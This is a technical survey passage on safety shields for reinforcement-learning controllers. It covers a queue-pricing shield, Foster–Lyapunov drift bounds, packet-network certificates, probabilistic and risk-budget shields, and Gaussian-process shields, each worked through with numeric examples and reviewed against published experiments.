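Capacity moves toward its target gradually, but a price change affects demand immediately. An increase in the target puts new units on order, and 20 per cent of the units on order start running at each step. If the target is below the running capacity, 20 per cent of the excess shuts down at each step.

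### The demand that remains

Congestion normally limits itself because tenants who mind delay stop submitting work once D reaches (wₖ − P)/δₖ. The table lists the six tenant types in the experiments and the backlog at which each one leaves, for a price of 4 and a capacity of 2.

| Type | Share of tenants | Weight w | Delay sensitivity δ | Stops submitting at backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 24 | 4.5 | 7.6 |
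| 2 | 15% | 18 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 15% | 16 | 1.5 | 13.6 |
| 4 | 10% | 15 | 1.1 | 17.0 |
| 5 | 30% | 12 | 0 | never |
| 6 | 20% | 10 | 0 | never |

Above a backlog of 17, only types 5 and 6 still submit work. Yan and colleagues call 17 the *drop-out threshold* for this price and capacity, and the demand that remains above it the *residual demand*, Λ₀(P). With these parameters it is

Λ₀(P) = 0.3(12/P − 1) + 0.2(10/P − 1) = 5.6/P − 0.5

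The drainability condition is

Λ₀(P) < Sμ

At a price of 4, residual demand is 0.9 and two units of capacity complete 1.6 units of work per step, so any backlog above 17 shrinks by 0.7 per step. At a price of 2.5, residual demand is 1.74, so the backlog grows by at least 0.14 per step, whatever its length. It grows faster when it is short because tenants who mind delay also submit work. At a price of about 2.67, residual demand equals capacity, and a backlog above 17 stays the same.

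A platform can easily miss this failure if it assumes that demand either responds to congestion or doesn't. Half of these tenants leave as delays grow, so the queue grows more slowly at first and may seem about to stabilise. Once that half has left, further delay doesn't reduce demand.

### An invariant interval for the backlog

For a fixed price and capacity that satisfy the condition, Yan and colleagues prove that the backlog eventually enters a bounded interval and stays there. The backlog falls by a fixed amount per step when it is above the drop-out threshold, so it reaches the threshold in finite time. When it is below the threshold, one step can add at most Λ_max(P), the demand at zero delay. The interval from zero to the threshold plus Λ_max(P) is therefore forward invariant. At a price of 4 and a capacity of 2, Λ_max is 2.65 and the interval runs from 0 to 19.65.

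The paper also proves that the backlog converges to a single level from any starting point, provided that demand doesn't react too strongly within one step. If it did, a short queue could attract so much work that it overshot. A sufficient condition, with the experiments' tenant types, is

22.8/((0.8S + 0.1)P²) ≤ 1

For the example the left side is 0.84, so the theorem applies, and the backlog settles at about 2.7. The theorem does not apply to every pair that satisfies the drainability condition, and a drainable queue can still give poor service. At full capacity, S = 4, and a price of 1.58, the left side is 2.76. Starting from an empty queue, the paper's recursion then settles at a backlog of about 20. The congestion signal there is about 6.2, which exceeds the delay targets of the two most sensitive types (4 and 6), and type 1 has already left. Both settling levels are calculated here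 and do not appear in the paper.

### How the shield corrects a price

The shield demands some room for error. It requires residual demand to be at most 95 per cent of service capacity, which gives a lowest safe price for every capacity:

P_safe(S) = 5.6/(0.76S + 0.5)

The lowest safe price is about 1.58 at a capacity of 4, 2.77 at 2 and 4.44 at 1. The platform may not charge more than 6, so no permitted price is safe when capacity is below about 0.57.

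The running capacity may be about to change, so the shield computes what it will be one step later if the platform adopts the proposed target. It then uses the smaller of the current and next values, called the *certified capacity*. This excludes units that will start or shut down in the next step.

If a safe price exists for the certified capacity, the shield keeps the proposed capacity target and raises the price to the lowest safe level if the proposed price is lower. If no safe price exists, the shield takes an emergency action, setting the price to its maximum of 6 and the capacity target to its maximum of 4.

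Suppose a learner with two running units and none on order repeatedly proposes a price of 2 and a target of zero. Capacity would fall to 1.6 at the next step, so the shield accepts the target but raises the price to 3.26. As capacity shrinks over the next four steps, the shield raises the price to 3.80, 4.38, 4.99 and 5.61. The sixth proposal would reduce capacity from 0.66 to 0.52, so the shield rejects it and executes the emergency action. By then the shield has allowed the learner to shut down two thirds of the platform's capacity, which may hurt the business, but the queue can still be drained.

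The computation takes time proportional to the number of tenant types that ignore delay. It does not require solving an optimisation problem, because residual demand depends on a single price and falls as that price rises.

### From one-step drift to an invariant set

Yan and colleagues prove that whenever the shield finds a safe price and the backlog is above the drop-out threshold, the backlog falls in the next step by at least 5 per cent of what the certified capacity can serve, unless it reaches zero first. They state that their analysis does not establish end-to-end stability for the full problem, in which price and capacity keep changing. The drop-out threshold changes with both, so a backlog above it at one step may be below it at the next. The proof that the backlog falls also does not cover the emergency action.

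With the paper's parameters, however, its equations imply more. The following argument is a calculation made here, not a theorem from the paper.

Suppose at least 0.5702 units of capacity (0.57 when rounded) are running. If the shield accepts a target, the certified capacity is at least 0.5702, and the next capacity is by definition at least as large as the certified capacity. If the shield executes the emergency action, it sets the target to the maximum, so no units shut down and capacity cannot fall. Capacity therefore stays at or above 0.5702 whatever the learner proposes. During an emergency, the price of 6 limits residual demand to 0.433, which is at most 95 per cent of what the running units can serve.

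The drainability condition therefore holds at every step, which leaves only the moving threshold to account for. The threshold is highest, at 40.3, when the capacity is 4 and the price is 1.58, the lowest safe price. If the backlog is below that threshold, one step adds at most 8.2 units of work and removes 3.2, so the backlog cannot exceed 45.3. Smaller capacities and higher prices give lower limits. The states with a capacity of at least 0.5702 and a backlog of at most 45.3 thus form an invariant set of the shielded system, and the induction used for the braking car applies here too. The experiments count a backlog of 50 as a crash. A backlog that starts between 45.3 and 50 can only fall, so no crash is possible from there either.

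This result has two weaknesses. At the minimum capacity, a large backlog may shrink by only 0.023 per step, so removing ten units of work could take more than 400 steps. The platform must also start inside the invariant set. If nothing is running or on order and the previous target was zero, two emergency steps bring capacity to 0.6. But if the previous target was already 4, the emergency action orders nothing, because only an increase in the target creates an order. Capacity then stays at zero forever. The paper's state space includes this state, though a platform that starts inside the set never reaches it.

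### When demand triples

The set is valid only for the tenants in the model. Suppose every tenant's weight w triples. Residual demand becomes

Λ₀(P) = 16.8/P − 0.5

which is 2.3 at the maximum price. A safe price then exists only if capacity is at least 3.03. A platform with two units running was well inside the old set, but now its backlog grows by at least 0.7 per step even at a price of 6.

The shield can recompute its price limit as soon as the new weights are available, but adding capacity takes longer. If capacity starts at 0.57 units, with nothing on order and a previous target of at most 1, the emergency action takes nine steps to raise it to 3.03. During the first eight steps, residual demand alone adds about 7.4 units to the backlog.

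Even with enough capacity, the old limit on the backlog no longer holds. Tripling the weights, the price and the delay together leaves every tenant's demand unchanged, so each backlog level from the earlier calculation also triples. At full capacity, the lowest safe price rises from 1.58 to 4.75, and the backlog at which the queue settles rises from about 20 to about 61, which exceeds the crash level of 50 even though the drainability condition holds throughout. If the learner always proposed a lower price than the shield allowed, a lasting surge that began with an empty queue would cause a crash after more than 100 steps.

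### What the simulations found

Yan and colleagues trained a Q-learner with and without the shield for 8,000 episodes of 200 steps. The share of actions the learner chose at random fell from 100 to 5 per cent over the first 80 per cent of training. Every 400 episodes, they tested the policy without random actions for 250 steps.

With the shield, the number of unsafe executed steps fell to zero, and far fewer training episodes ended in a crash. The average return in evaluation was 339.04 with the shield and 30.64 without it. The return is revenue minus operating costs and penalties for delay and for changing the target.

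The count of unsafe steps is weaker evidence than the returns. The paper calls a step unsafe if it violates the 95 per cent rule, which the shield itself enforces, so a correctly programmed shield must have no unsafe steps as long as a safe price exists. Crashes are a more independent measure because they depend on the backlog itself. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain a simpler precaution, such as a fixed minimum price and capacity, would bring.

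Another test tripled the weights from step 40 to step 70, using policies trained on normal demand. The unshielded policy often proposed prices below the safe level, and its backlog rose towards the limit. With the shield, the price went up during the burst, the backlog stayed bounded, and the system later returned to a stable level. The shield received the tripled weights at every step, but a real platform would have to estimate them from its tenants' behaviour.

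Yan and colleagues report that the shielded actions satisfied the price rule throughout the burst. By the paper's definitions, this is possible only if at least 3.03 units of capacity were already running when the burst began. The test therefore shows how the shield handles a burst with enough spare capacity, but provides little evidence about a platform with less. The burst also lasted only 30 steps, too short for the slow climb towards 61.

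The shield also works with a planner. Yan and colleagues filtered every action in a grid version of the model and computed the best policy for the filtered system. Planning 150 steps ahead produced almost the same backlog as planning over an infinite horizon, including when they ran the policies outside the grid.

All these simulations are deterministic. Tenants respond immediately and exactly as the formula predicts, and work flows in smoothly instead of arriving as separate jobs. Yan and colleagues say that random arrivals or service would need a different kind of certificate, which they leave to future work.

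### Drift when arrivals are random

Queues with random arrivals can be analysed with a *Foster–Lyapunov* argument, which goes back to Foster (1953), *On the Stochastic Matrices Associated with Certain Queuing Processes*. Foster gave general criteria for whether a random process keeps returning to its states, and applied them to queues. His best-known criterion uses a non-negative function of the state, which serves as a Lyapunov function. Suppose that outside some finite set of states, the function's expected value falls by at least a fixed amount at each step, and that from inside the set its expected next value is finite. If the process can reach every state from every other, it then keeps returning to each state, and the average time between returns is finite.

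Neely (2010), in *Queue Stability and Probability 1 Convergence via Lyapunov Optimization*, uses half the squared backlog as the function. For a single queue with random arrivals A and service s per step, squaring the update gives

Qₜ₊₁²/2 − Qₜ²/2 ≤ Qₜ(A − s) + (A − s)²/2

If average arrivals are below service by ε, the expected value of the first term on the right is −εQₜ. If B is an upper limit on the expected value of the second, the expected change is at most

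B − εQₜ

Adding this up over many steps limits the average backlog. The function cannot become negative, so its total expected decrease cannexceed its starting value plus its total increase. The long-run average expected backlog is therefore at most B/ε.

For example, suppose that at each step two jobs arrive with probability 0.4 and none otherwise, and the server can complete one job. Average arrivals are 0.8 per step, so ε is 0.2. The difference between arrivals and service is always plus or minus one, so B is 0.5. The bound on the average backlog is therefore 2.5, and the exact average is 2.

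This does not guarantee a maximum backlog. In the example, the backlog is at least 20 in about one step out of 3,300, and given enough time it exceeds any level. Neely shows that if very large sudden changes are rare enough, the drift condition implies six common forms of queue stability. These include a bound on the average backlog over almost every individual run, but none of them sets a maximum.

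### A trusted scheduler for long queues

A shield can use this argument by letting a learner manage short queues and a trusted scheduler manage long ones. *Intervention-Assisted Policy Gradient Methods for Online Stochastic Queuing Network Optimization* (Wigmore, Shrader and Modiano, 2024) does this for communication networks with random arrivals and link capacities. It describes a feedback loop that resembles the failure of Q-learning. A neural network makes poor decisions at queue lengths it has not seen in training, and these decisions lengthen the queues further.

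A shield can divide the states into a finite learning region and everything outside it. The neural network makes the decisions inside the region, and a classical scheduler such as *MaxWeight* takes over outside it. MaxWeight multiplies each queue's length by the current capacity of its link and serves the queue with the largest product.

Outside the learning region, the scheduler makes the Lyapunov function fall on average, except in a finite set of states where it may let queues grow. Inside the region, even the neural network's worst decisions can increase the function by only a limited amount, because arrivals are bounded and there are finitely many states. Together, these facts satisfy the drift condition, so the long-run average backlog is finite whatever the network does.

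The learner may therefore leave the region, unlike a car, which must never leave its safe set. Choosing the region's size also involves a trade-off. The proof works for any finite region, but a larger one allows longer queues before the scheduler takes over and increases the constant in the bound. In simulations, the combined method outperformed both classical schedulers and earlier online learning algorithms. This is consistent with the known weakness of MaxWeight, which keeps queues stable but can leave packets waiting longer than necessary.

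### A cap and a trigger for packet networks

*Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) combines a hard cap on the backlog with a drift condition. The shield needs a declared upper limit Ā on the packets that can arrive in each step. It controls s, the number of packets removed, which includes both served and dropped packets.

The cap is an invariance condition. To keep the next backlog at or below Q_max, the shield requires

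s ≥ Q + Ā − Q_max

The drift condition applies only once the backlog reaches a trigger level Q_hi, below the cap:

if Q ≥ Q_hi, then s ≥ Ā + ε

For example, let the cap be 100 packets, the trigger level 80, the arrival limit 25 and ε equal to 2. At a backlog of 79, the trigger is inactive and the cap requires removing at least 4 packets. At 90, the cap requires removing 15, but the trigger requires 27, so the backlog falls by at least 2. The backlog could stay at 100 indefinitely under the cap alone, or rise from 79 to 104 under the trigger alone.

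When a proposal violates either condition, the shield corrects it by projection. Bilal and colleagues prove that the cap holds from one step to the next, and they apply a Foster–Lyapunov argument to the squared backlog to bound the long-run average backlog. That bound can be very loose. In the example, if the equipment can remove at most 40 packets per step, their formula bounds the average at about 2,136 packets. A direct calculation from the same assumptions gives a much tighter bound. Below 80 packets, the backlog grows by at most 25 per step, and from 80 upwards it falls, so a queue that starts below 105 packets stays below 105. The Foster–Lyapunov argument adds little here because the arrival limit already rules out the large random bursts for which such arguments are useful.

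The trigger also requires more capacity than Neely's random queue, where service only has to exceed average arrivals. Whenever the queue is long, the trigger requires removals to exceed the largest declared arrivals. If packets arrive at an average of 15 per step with peaks of 25, a link that can serve 20 can handle the average but can satisfy the trigger only by dropping packets. A GPU platform in the same position can raise its price to deter some of the work before it arrives.

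If no action satisfies all the constraints, the shield reports the step as infeasible and executes a fallback that balances the size of the shortfall against the distance from the proposed action. It records the shortfall, and the guarantee does not cover that step. The shield also flags when arrivals exceed the declared limit. The guarantee assumes that the equipment delivers at least a known fraction of the requested service, since real schedulers handle whole packets and do not follow their targets exactly.

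Queues in a network feed one another, so each shield also tells the next queues downstream the most it may send them. In a network without loops, these limits can be computed in order from the sources to the destinations. A loop needs an additional condition. Suppose a queue receives up to 10 packets per step from outside, and half of everything it sends comes back. The limit on returning packets is then half of 10, plus half of that 5, and so on, which adds up to 10. If everything came back, the sum would grow forever. Bilal and colleagues prove that consistent limits exist if one trip around the loop reduces traffic overall, which control engineers call a *small-gain* condition.

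The shield was tested in a Python simulation with three controllers. One served queues in proportion to their backlogs, one acted at random, and one deliberately starved some queues. The shield hardly changed the results of the first two. With the third, it greatly reduced the longest delays and restored throughput, although some steps remained infeasible. As the declared arrival limits were made too optimistic, violations became more frequent, valid certificates rarer and delays longer.

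For 512 queues, the check took 0.34 milliseconds on average, within a control interval of one millisecond. This excludes the time to run the controller and read the network's counters. Bilal and colleagues have not yet measured how closely a real Linux scheduler or hardware queue follows the shield's targets, so the guarantee still depends on an assumption about what fraction of the requested service is delivered.

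## What can a shield guarantee when outcomes are random?

The packet-network shield needs a declared limit on arrivals, and the braking car's shield needs a worst case for its brakes. Planning for the worst case can leave the controller with no useful actions. If the car's brakes have any chance of failing completely, the maximal safe set shrinks to the states in which the car is standing still in front of the line. Könighofer and colleagues make this point about sensors and actuators in general. Assuming that they never fail is too optimistic, but assuming that they always fail is too pessimistic to be useful. The designer can instead assign each outcome a probability and limit the probability of reaching a failure state.

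### How small risks add up

A limit on the probability of failure means little unless the designer says what period it covers. Suppose a shield lets the controller take a 0.001 risk of failure at every step. The probability of failing within 1,000 steps is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, that is 100 seconds of driving.

To keep the total risk low, the designer has to divide an overall limit among the steps. *RECREG* (2026) proves that if the risk limits for the individual steps add up to at most ε, the shielded system stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε, provided that its safe policy could meet the overall limit from the start. The proof adds up the probabilities of failure at each step, which works even if the failures are not independent. A limit of 1 per cent divided equally over 1,000 steps allows a risk of 0.00001 per step.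 If the run has no end, the limits have to shrink. The designer could give half of the 1 per cent to the first step, a quarter to the second and so on, but by the twentieth step the limit would be below one in 100 million.

A guarantee that lasts forever also requires more of the system. *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets* (2019) relies on the fact that any set in which a controller can keep the system forever with a given probability contains a robustly controlled invariant set. So a system can have a 95 per cent chance of staying safe forever only if there is some region where it can stay safe whatever happens. For the car with unreliable brakes, that region is the set of states in which the car is stationary. Most probabilistic shields therefore use a finite horizon of h steps, which might be the length of a mission or the life of a battery.

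### Least achievable risk

Könighofer and colleagues define a probabilistic shield through the least achievable probability of failure. Write mₕ(s) for the probability of reaching a failure state within h steps from state s if every future action is as safe as possible. It equals 1 if s is a failure state. For any other state, m₀(s) = 0 and

mₕ(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · mₕ₋₁(s′)

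where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. A program computes m₁ for all states from m₀, then m₂ from m₁, up to the horizon. The time this takes is proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. The shield then allows action a in state s if

Σ P(s′ | s, a) · mₕ₋₁(s′) ≤ ε

In a worst-case safety game, by contrast, one possible bad outcome rules out an action, however improbable that outcome is. If the system reaches a state where no action passes the test, the shield needs a fallback, such as landing the drone or allowing only the safest action available.

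### The four-step example

The test assumes that the controller will behave as safely as possible after the present action, but nothing forces it to. Könighofer and colleagues show the consequence with a four-step example. At each step the controller chooses between action A, which is safe, and action B, which fails with probability 0.1. The overall probability of failure must not exceed 0.1, so the controller may take B at most once.

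B passes the test at the first step because choosing A three times afterwards would keep the total failure probability at 0.1. After each step the system survives, the shield repeats the calculation from the new state. B again adds only 0.1 if A is chosen for any remaining steps, so it passes at all four steps. A controller that always chooses B fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent.

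A shield can avoid this by tracking the risk already taken and allowing B only if the controller has not used it before. Könighofer and colleagues object that such rules tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they restrict a controller because of earlier risks that did no harm. They choose the shield without memory and accept that it may not enforce the overall limit. A third option is to forbid B outright, which works here but can leave no permitted action in systems where even the best action carries some risk.

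Whether a shield can acceptably ignore past risk depends on what the limit was for. A drone that has survived B is in no more danger than one that took A, so past risk is irrelevant to a decision about this drone alone. But it matters to an operator who sends out 1,000 drones and has promised at most 100 losses on average, because the shield without memory allows 344. Memoryless shields are also common in newer work. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one to keep the computation tractable, and acknowledges that the system may reach states where the guarantee no longer holds.

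### A drone in the wind

Könighofer and colleagues tested their shield on a simulated drone that learns to deliver a package without hitting a building. Each cell of the grid has its own wind direction, and at each step the wind has a 5 per cent chance of displacing the drone. The shields used a 20-step lookahead and thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05.

Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest and narrowest route, which had a relatively high risk of collision. With a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly farther from them. With a threshold of 0, it flew all the way around them and earned a lower final reward. Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions during training. More surprisingly, the drone learned faster and earned more with either shield that allowed some risk than with the strictest shield or none.

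These results come from one simulated map, so the ranking may not carry over to other tasks. The thresholds also don't cap the collision rate per flight, because the shield repeats its 20-step test at every step, as in the four-step example. A drone that keeps choosing risky actions can therefore collide on more than 5 per cent of flights.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

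A worst-case shield can meet both requirements of *Shield Synthesis* by making every controller safe and never interfering with one that was already safe. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1 on the probability of a safety violation, there are systems for which no shield meets both requirements, even if it remembers the full history.

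Their proof uses only five states. Suppose a coin toss sends a car to a left or a right junction, each with a safe road and a road that always ends in a crash, and the probability of a crash may be at most 50 per cent. A controller that takes the fatal road at only one of the junctions crashes half the time, which is within the limit. One such controller takes it only at the left junction and another only at the right, so a shield that never interferes with either must allow the fatal road at both. It would then also allow a controller that takes the fatal road at both junctions and always crashes. The shield cannot distinguish this controller from the other two because it receives a proposal at only one junction on any trip. The problem disappears when the limit is zero, because the fatal road is then unacceptable whatever the controller would have done at the other junction.

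A shield must therefore assume something about the trips that did not happen. Heck and colleagues' *optimistic* shield assumes that the controller would have been as safe as possible on them. It adds up the *incurred risk* along the current run. Each action contributes the amount by which it raises the lowest achievable probability of failure, multiplied by the probability of reaching the point where the action is taken. The shield allows an action as long as this sum plus the unavoidable risk at the start stays within the limit.

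In the four-step example, the first B contributes 0.1. A second would contribute 0.9 × 0.1 and bring the sum to 0.19, so the shield blocks it and the limit holds. The same rule fails at the junctions. The fatal road contributes 0.5 on either side, which is within the limit, so the shield allows it on both sides and a reckless car always crashes. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe controller, but it guarantees only that the actions on each run match those of some safe controller.

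The *pessimistic* shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour everywhere else. It is always safe, but it lets a controller take risks only after the controller has avoided earlier ones. In the four-step example, the worst controller fails with probability 0.344. The worst case falls to 0.1 only after three safe actions, so the shield doesn't allow B until the last step. At the junctions, it never allows the fatal road. In Heck and colleagues' experiments, it permitted the same actions as a shield that tolerates no avoidable risk.

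### Deciding which risks to allow

Some shields between these two are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed any additional controller. Heck and colleagues call them *saturated* and prove that at least one exists for every system and every achievable limit. At the junctions, one saturated shield allows the fatal road only on the left and another only on the right. A third allows it on either side with a probability of at most one half. The safety specification does not determine which of them to use, so someone has to decide which risks are worth taking.

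Heck and colleagues use the controller's past behaviour to decide what the shield permits. Their offline method starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through a log of what the controller proposed and in which circumstances. It adds each proposal to the permitted ones if even the worst controller that the enlarged shield allows would stay within the limit. The order of the log affects which proposals are added. If the log begins with a trip to the left junction, the fatal road on the left uses up the whole allowance.

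An online version does the same between runs, so it needs no log in advance. It blocks a new risky proposal the first time and may allow it from the next run on. Updating during a run would be unsafe. For example, a car sent left or right would then get permission to take the fatal road on that side, so every car would crash even though each update would be safe on its own.

The table gives results for a simulated delivery drone whose controller ignores safety, with a limit of 20 per cent.

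| Shield | Probability of failure | Proposed actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Allows only the safest actions | 0% | 20.7% |
| Allows a fixed amount of extra risk per action | 24.0% | 100% |
| Built online | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built offline from a log | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Built offline, without memory | 5.4% | 23.9% |

The shield with a fixed allowance per action never intervened here and failed to meet the limit. Heck and colleagues found such shields hard to tune because, in many of the tests, the shields behaved either like the strictest shield or like no shield at all. The offline shield used the whole limit and allowed three times as many actions as the strictest one. Without memory, it lost most of that gain. In a battery-management task, however, the memoryless version sometimes allowed more actions than the version with memory, because it can apply what it learns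 from one run to many others.

The shield still restricts controllers that don't need protection. A more cautious controller for the same drone failed in only 1.4 per cent of runs without a shield, far below the limit, but the offline shield blocked 14.5 per cent of its actions. The shield blocks any risky choice that it has not yet added from the log, even if the controller is safe overall. The log brought no gain for a controller that chose actions at random, presumably because long random flights rarely repeat.

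The shields needed moderate computing resources. Even the online shield handled at least 700 queries a second, and none needed more than 500 megabytes of additional memory. All of them require a complete model of the safety-relevant probabilities.

### Declaring the risk in advance

The impossibility proof depends on the shield's not knowing what the controller would have done at the other junction. If the controller has to declare this before the coin toss, the proof no longer applies. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attach a risk budget q to every state. Along with an action a, the learner chooses a budget v(s′) for each possible next state, subject to

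Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) ≤ q

The budget in each state must be at least the lowest achievable probability of failure from that state, so it must be 1 in a failure state. Since the average budget can never rise and every run that fails reaches a budget of 1, the probability of ever failing cannot exceed the initial budget.

In the four-step example, the learner starts with a budget of 0.1. If it takes B, the failure state needs a budget of 1, which uses up the entire 0.1 and leaves none for the surviving branch. The learner can then take only A. If it starts with A instead, it keeps its 0.1. At the junctions, a learner with a budget of 0.5 can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, or the reverse, but not 1 to both.

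This shield reduces performance very little. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learner behind the shield can match the reward of any safe policy if the least achievable probabilities are exact. The paper's version of the shield also covers probabilities known only within a range. However, the controller must state its budgets, which a human pilot or a finished neural network does not do. The learner also has more to learn, because its choices include the budgets.

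Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall tested the method on six small simulated tasks with limits between 0.1 and 5 per cent. The shielded learner stayed within its limit throughout training. In two of the tasks, a robot must cross a grid containing a lava field, with at most a 1 per cent chance of falling in. The robot moves in a random direction 4 per cent of the time. The unshielded learner settled almost immediately on the straight route. The shielded one took much longer to find a safe route, but then earned nearly the full reward. Two standard methods that build the constraint into training learned to respect it in these tests but did not maximise the reward. *ProSh* (2025) extends risk budgets to learners without a known model, but its properties hold only approximately and on average.

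### Invariant sets with a probability attached

Invariant sets, such as those of the braking car, also have a probabilistic version. A set is an (N, ε) *probabilistic controlled invariant set* if, from each of its states, some policy keeps the system in the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. After N successful steps the system is still in the set, so the policy can start again, but the risk accumulates. With N = 20 and ε = 0.05, the guaranteed probability of staying in the set for 200 steps is only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent.

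To find the largest such set, a program can delete states as in the safety game. For a candidate set Ω, it works backwards from the last step:

p_N(x) = 1

pⱼ(x) = max over u ∈ U of the expected value of pⱼ₊₁ at the next state

for every x in Ω, with p = 0 outside. Then p₀(x) is the best achievable probability of staying in Ω for all N steps. The program deletes every state where it is below 1 − ε and repeats the calculation for the smaller set.

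This calculation needs the transition probabilities. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, estimate what they need from recorded transitions. In a *linear* Markov decision process, a known list of d features describes each pair of state and action, and every transition probability is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights. The expected value of pⱼ₊₁ is then also a weighted sum of the features, so at each stage the program can use least squares to estimate just d weights, however many states there are.

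It then subtracts a margin that is larger where there is less data, so that with high confidence it underestimates the probability of staying in the set. The result involves two probabilities, the risk ε that a run leaves the set and the chance that the data were misleading and the set is wrong.

A set that passes the test on the data used to find it may have passed by luck. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore use one batch of data to propose a set and an independent batch to certify it. If the designer keeps testing new sets on the same second batch, the stated confidence no longer holds.

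As in the four-step example, the backward calculation lists acceptable actions for each step, but an action is acceptable only if suitable actions follow it. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that a learner loses the N-step guarantee if it picks freely from the lists at successive steps. With N = 1, the learner can use the lists directly, but ε is then a risk per step.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the shield on a version of MountainCar, a standard task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The car had to keep its position and speed within fixed limits. For each of two learning algorithms, 9 of 30 training runs stayed within the limits without the shield, and all 30 did with it. With the shield, the number of runs that reached the goal at least once rose from 23 to 28 for one algorithm and fell from 23 to 20 for the other. They attribute the fall to the shield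 being conservative near the edge of the set, since the car needs momentum to climb out of the valley.

These results are better evidence that the shield works in practice than that the probabilistic guarantee holds. The simulated car's motion has no randomness, so the experiment did not test a limit on the risk from random outcomes. The car also does not meet the theory's assumption that a weighted sum of finitely many features can represent the outcomes. Its next state is a single exact point that varies with the starting point, and no such sum can represent infinitely many of these points.

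## How can the certificate keep up with an uncertain or changing system?

Worst-case and probabilistic shields both rely on a description of the system written or learned in advance. The certificate reliably remains valid if only the controller changes later, but it may not if the system changes or the description was wrong from the start.

### A new controller or a new car

The safety proof does not depend on the controller, so it still holds if an update makes a cautious driving policy reckless. The braking car's shield only has to intervene more often.

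Suppose instead that heavy rain reduces the car's maximum braking b from 5 to 3 m/s². At 20 m/s the car needs 66.7 metres to stop instead of 40. The old set, d ≥ v²/10, is no longer invariant. At 50 metres the shield still calculates a margin of 10 metres, although no action can prevent a crash. If the car coasts to 40 metres before the shield brakes, it reaches the line at 12.6 m/s.

Even if the controller learns the new value immediately, it may be too late. If the rain starts when the car is at 50 metres, a car that was safe may suddenly be in a state where no control action can keep it safe, even though the shield made no mistake. The GPU platform was in a similar position when its tenants' demand suddenly tripled. A certificate can protect against a change for the worse only if it already keeps the system in states that would remain safe afterwards, or if the change is slow enough for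 the system to move to such states in time. A change for the better is harmless because the safe set grows and still contains the car's current state.

### Planning for the worst case

The simplest response is to plan for the weakest braking from the start. If the brakes may deliver anything from 3 to 5 m/s², the set is d ≥ v²/6. The guarantee then holds at every step, needs no data, and remains valid after a sudden change within that range. But at 20 m/s on a dry road, where the brakes deliver 5 m/s², the car stays 26.7 metres farther away than necessary.

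*Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) gives a general rule for the size of the margin. If the model's prediction of how fast the state changes is wrong by at most δ, and the certificate's gradient never exceeds L in length, then the certificate's predicted rate of change is wrong by at most Lδ. The shield therefore tightens its inequality by Lδ.

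Tightening the inequality may not be enough if the set stays the same. With the original barrier function, h = d − v²/10, brakes that are weaker by 2 m/s² can make h fall 8 metres per second faster than predicted when the car travels at 20 m/s. At the edge of the set, the tightened test therefore requires h to rise by at least 8 metres per second in the model, but full braking only keeps it constant, so no action passes. With the smaller set, defined by h = d − v²/6, the dry-road model predicts that full braking at the same speed raises h by 13.3 metres per second. The weaker brakes can reduce this rate by exactly the same amount, so full braking passes the tightened test.

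### Learning the error with a Gaussian process

A worst-case bound never improves as the car drives, but a *Gaussian process* can use what the car observes. This statistical model predicts an unknown function from samples, giving a mean and a variance for every input. The variance is small near earlier observations and large far from them. If a few hard stops narrowed the plausible braking deceleration from 3–5 to 4.6–5 m/s², the distance needed to stop from 20 m/s would fall from 66.7 to 43.5 metres.

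*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) builds a shield on this idea. It assumes that the designer has a linear fallback controller and an invariant set for it, and it uses a Gaussian process to model the rest of the dynamics. The shield runs the model predictive shielding test with this uncertain model. It predicts a series of ellipsoids, rather than a single path, that should contain the state with high probability for up to N steps under the fallback. The shield allows the learner's action if every ellipsoid avoids the failure states and the last one lies inside the invariant set.

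As data accumulate, the ellipsoids shrink and more states pass the test. This enlarges the region from which the shield treats the fallback as able to return the system to the invariant set, but the invariant set itself does not grow.

The guarantee is probabilistic. The risks tolerated at each step again add up, so at 0.0001 per step, a run that starts in the invariant set stays safe with a probability of at least 98 per cent for 200 steps and 90 per cent for 1,000. The bound also requires the Gaussian process to be *calibrated*, meaning that its errors stay within a set multiple of its predicted uncertainty. The theorem assumes that this holds with probability 1 − δ.

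It also assumes that the predicted states are approximately Gaussian. Even if they are, the ellipsoids are too small to contain the state with the nominal probability, because the shield sizes them with a formula for a single variable. At a nominal risk of 0.0001, a Gaussian state with four variables falls outside its ellipsoid about 0.8 per cent of the time. The chance of crossing any one straight boundary that the ellipsoid clears is still at most 0.0001, but these chances add up across boundaries and across the N predicted steps.

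Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each, and found no violations at the end of training. Some violations occurred early in training, before the Gaussian process was well calibrated, a period the theorem does not cover. On a version of MountainCar, the shield scored 91.3, while two shields given the exact dynamics scored 85.1 and 81.2. On a cart that must balance a pole while moving at a target speed, it scored 30.7, against 65.1 for the better of those two.

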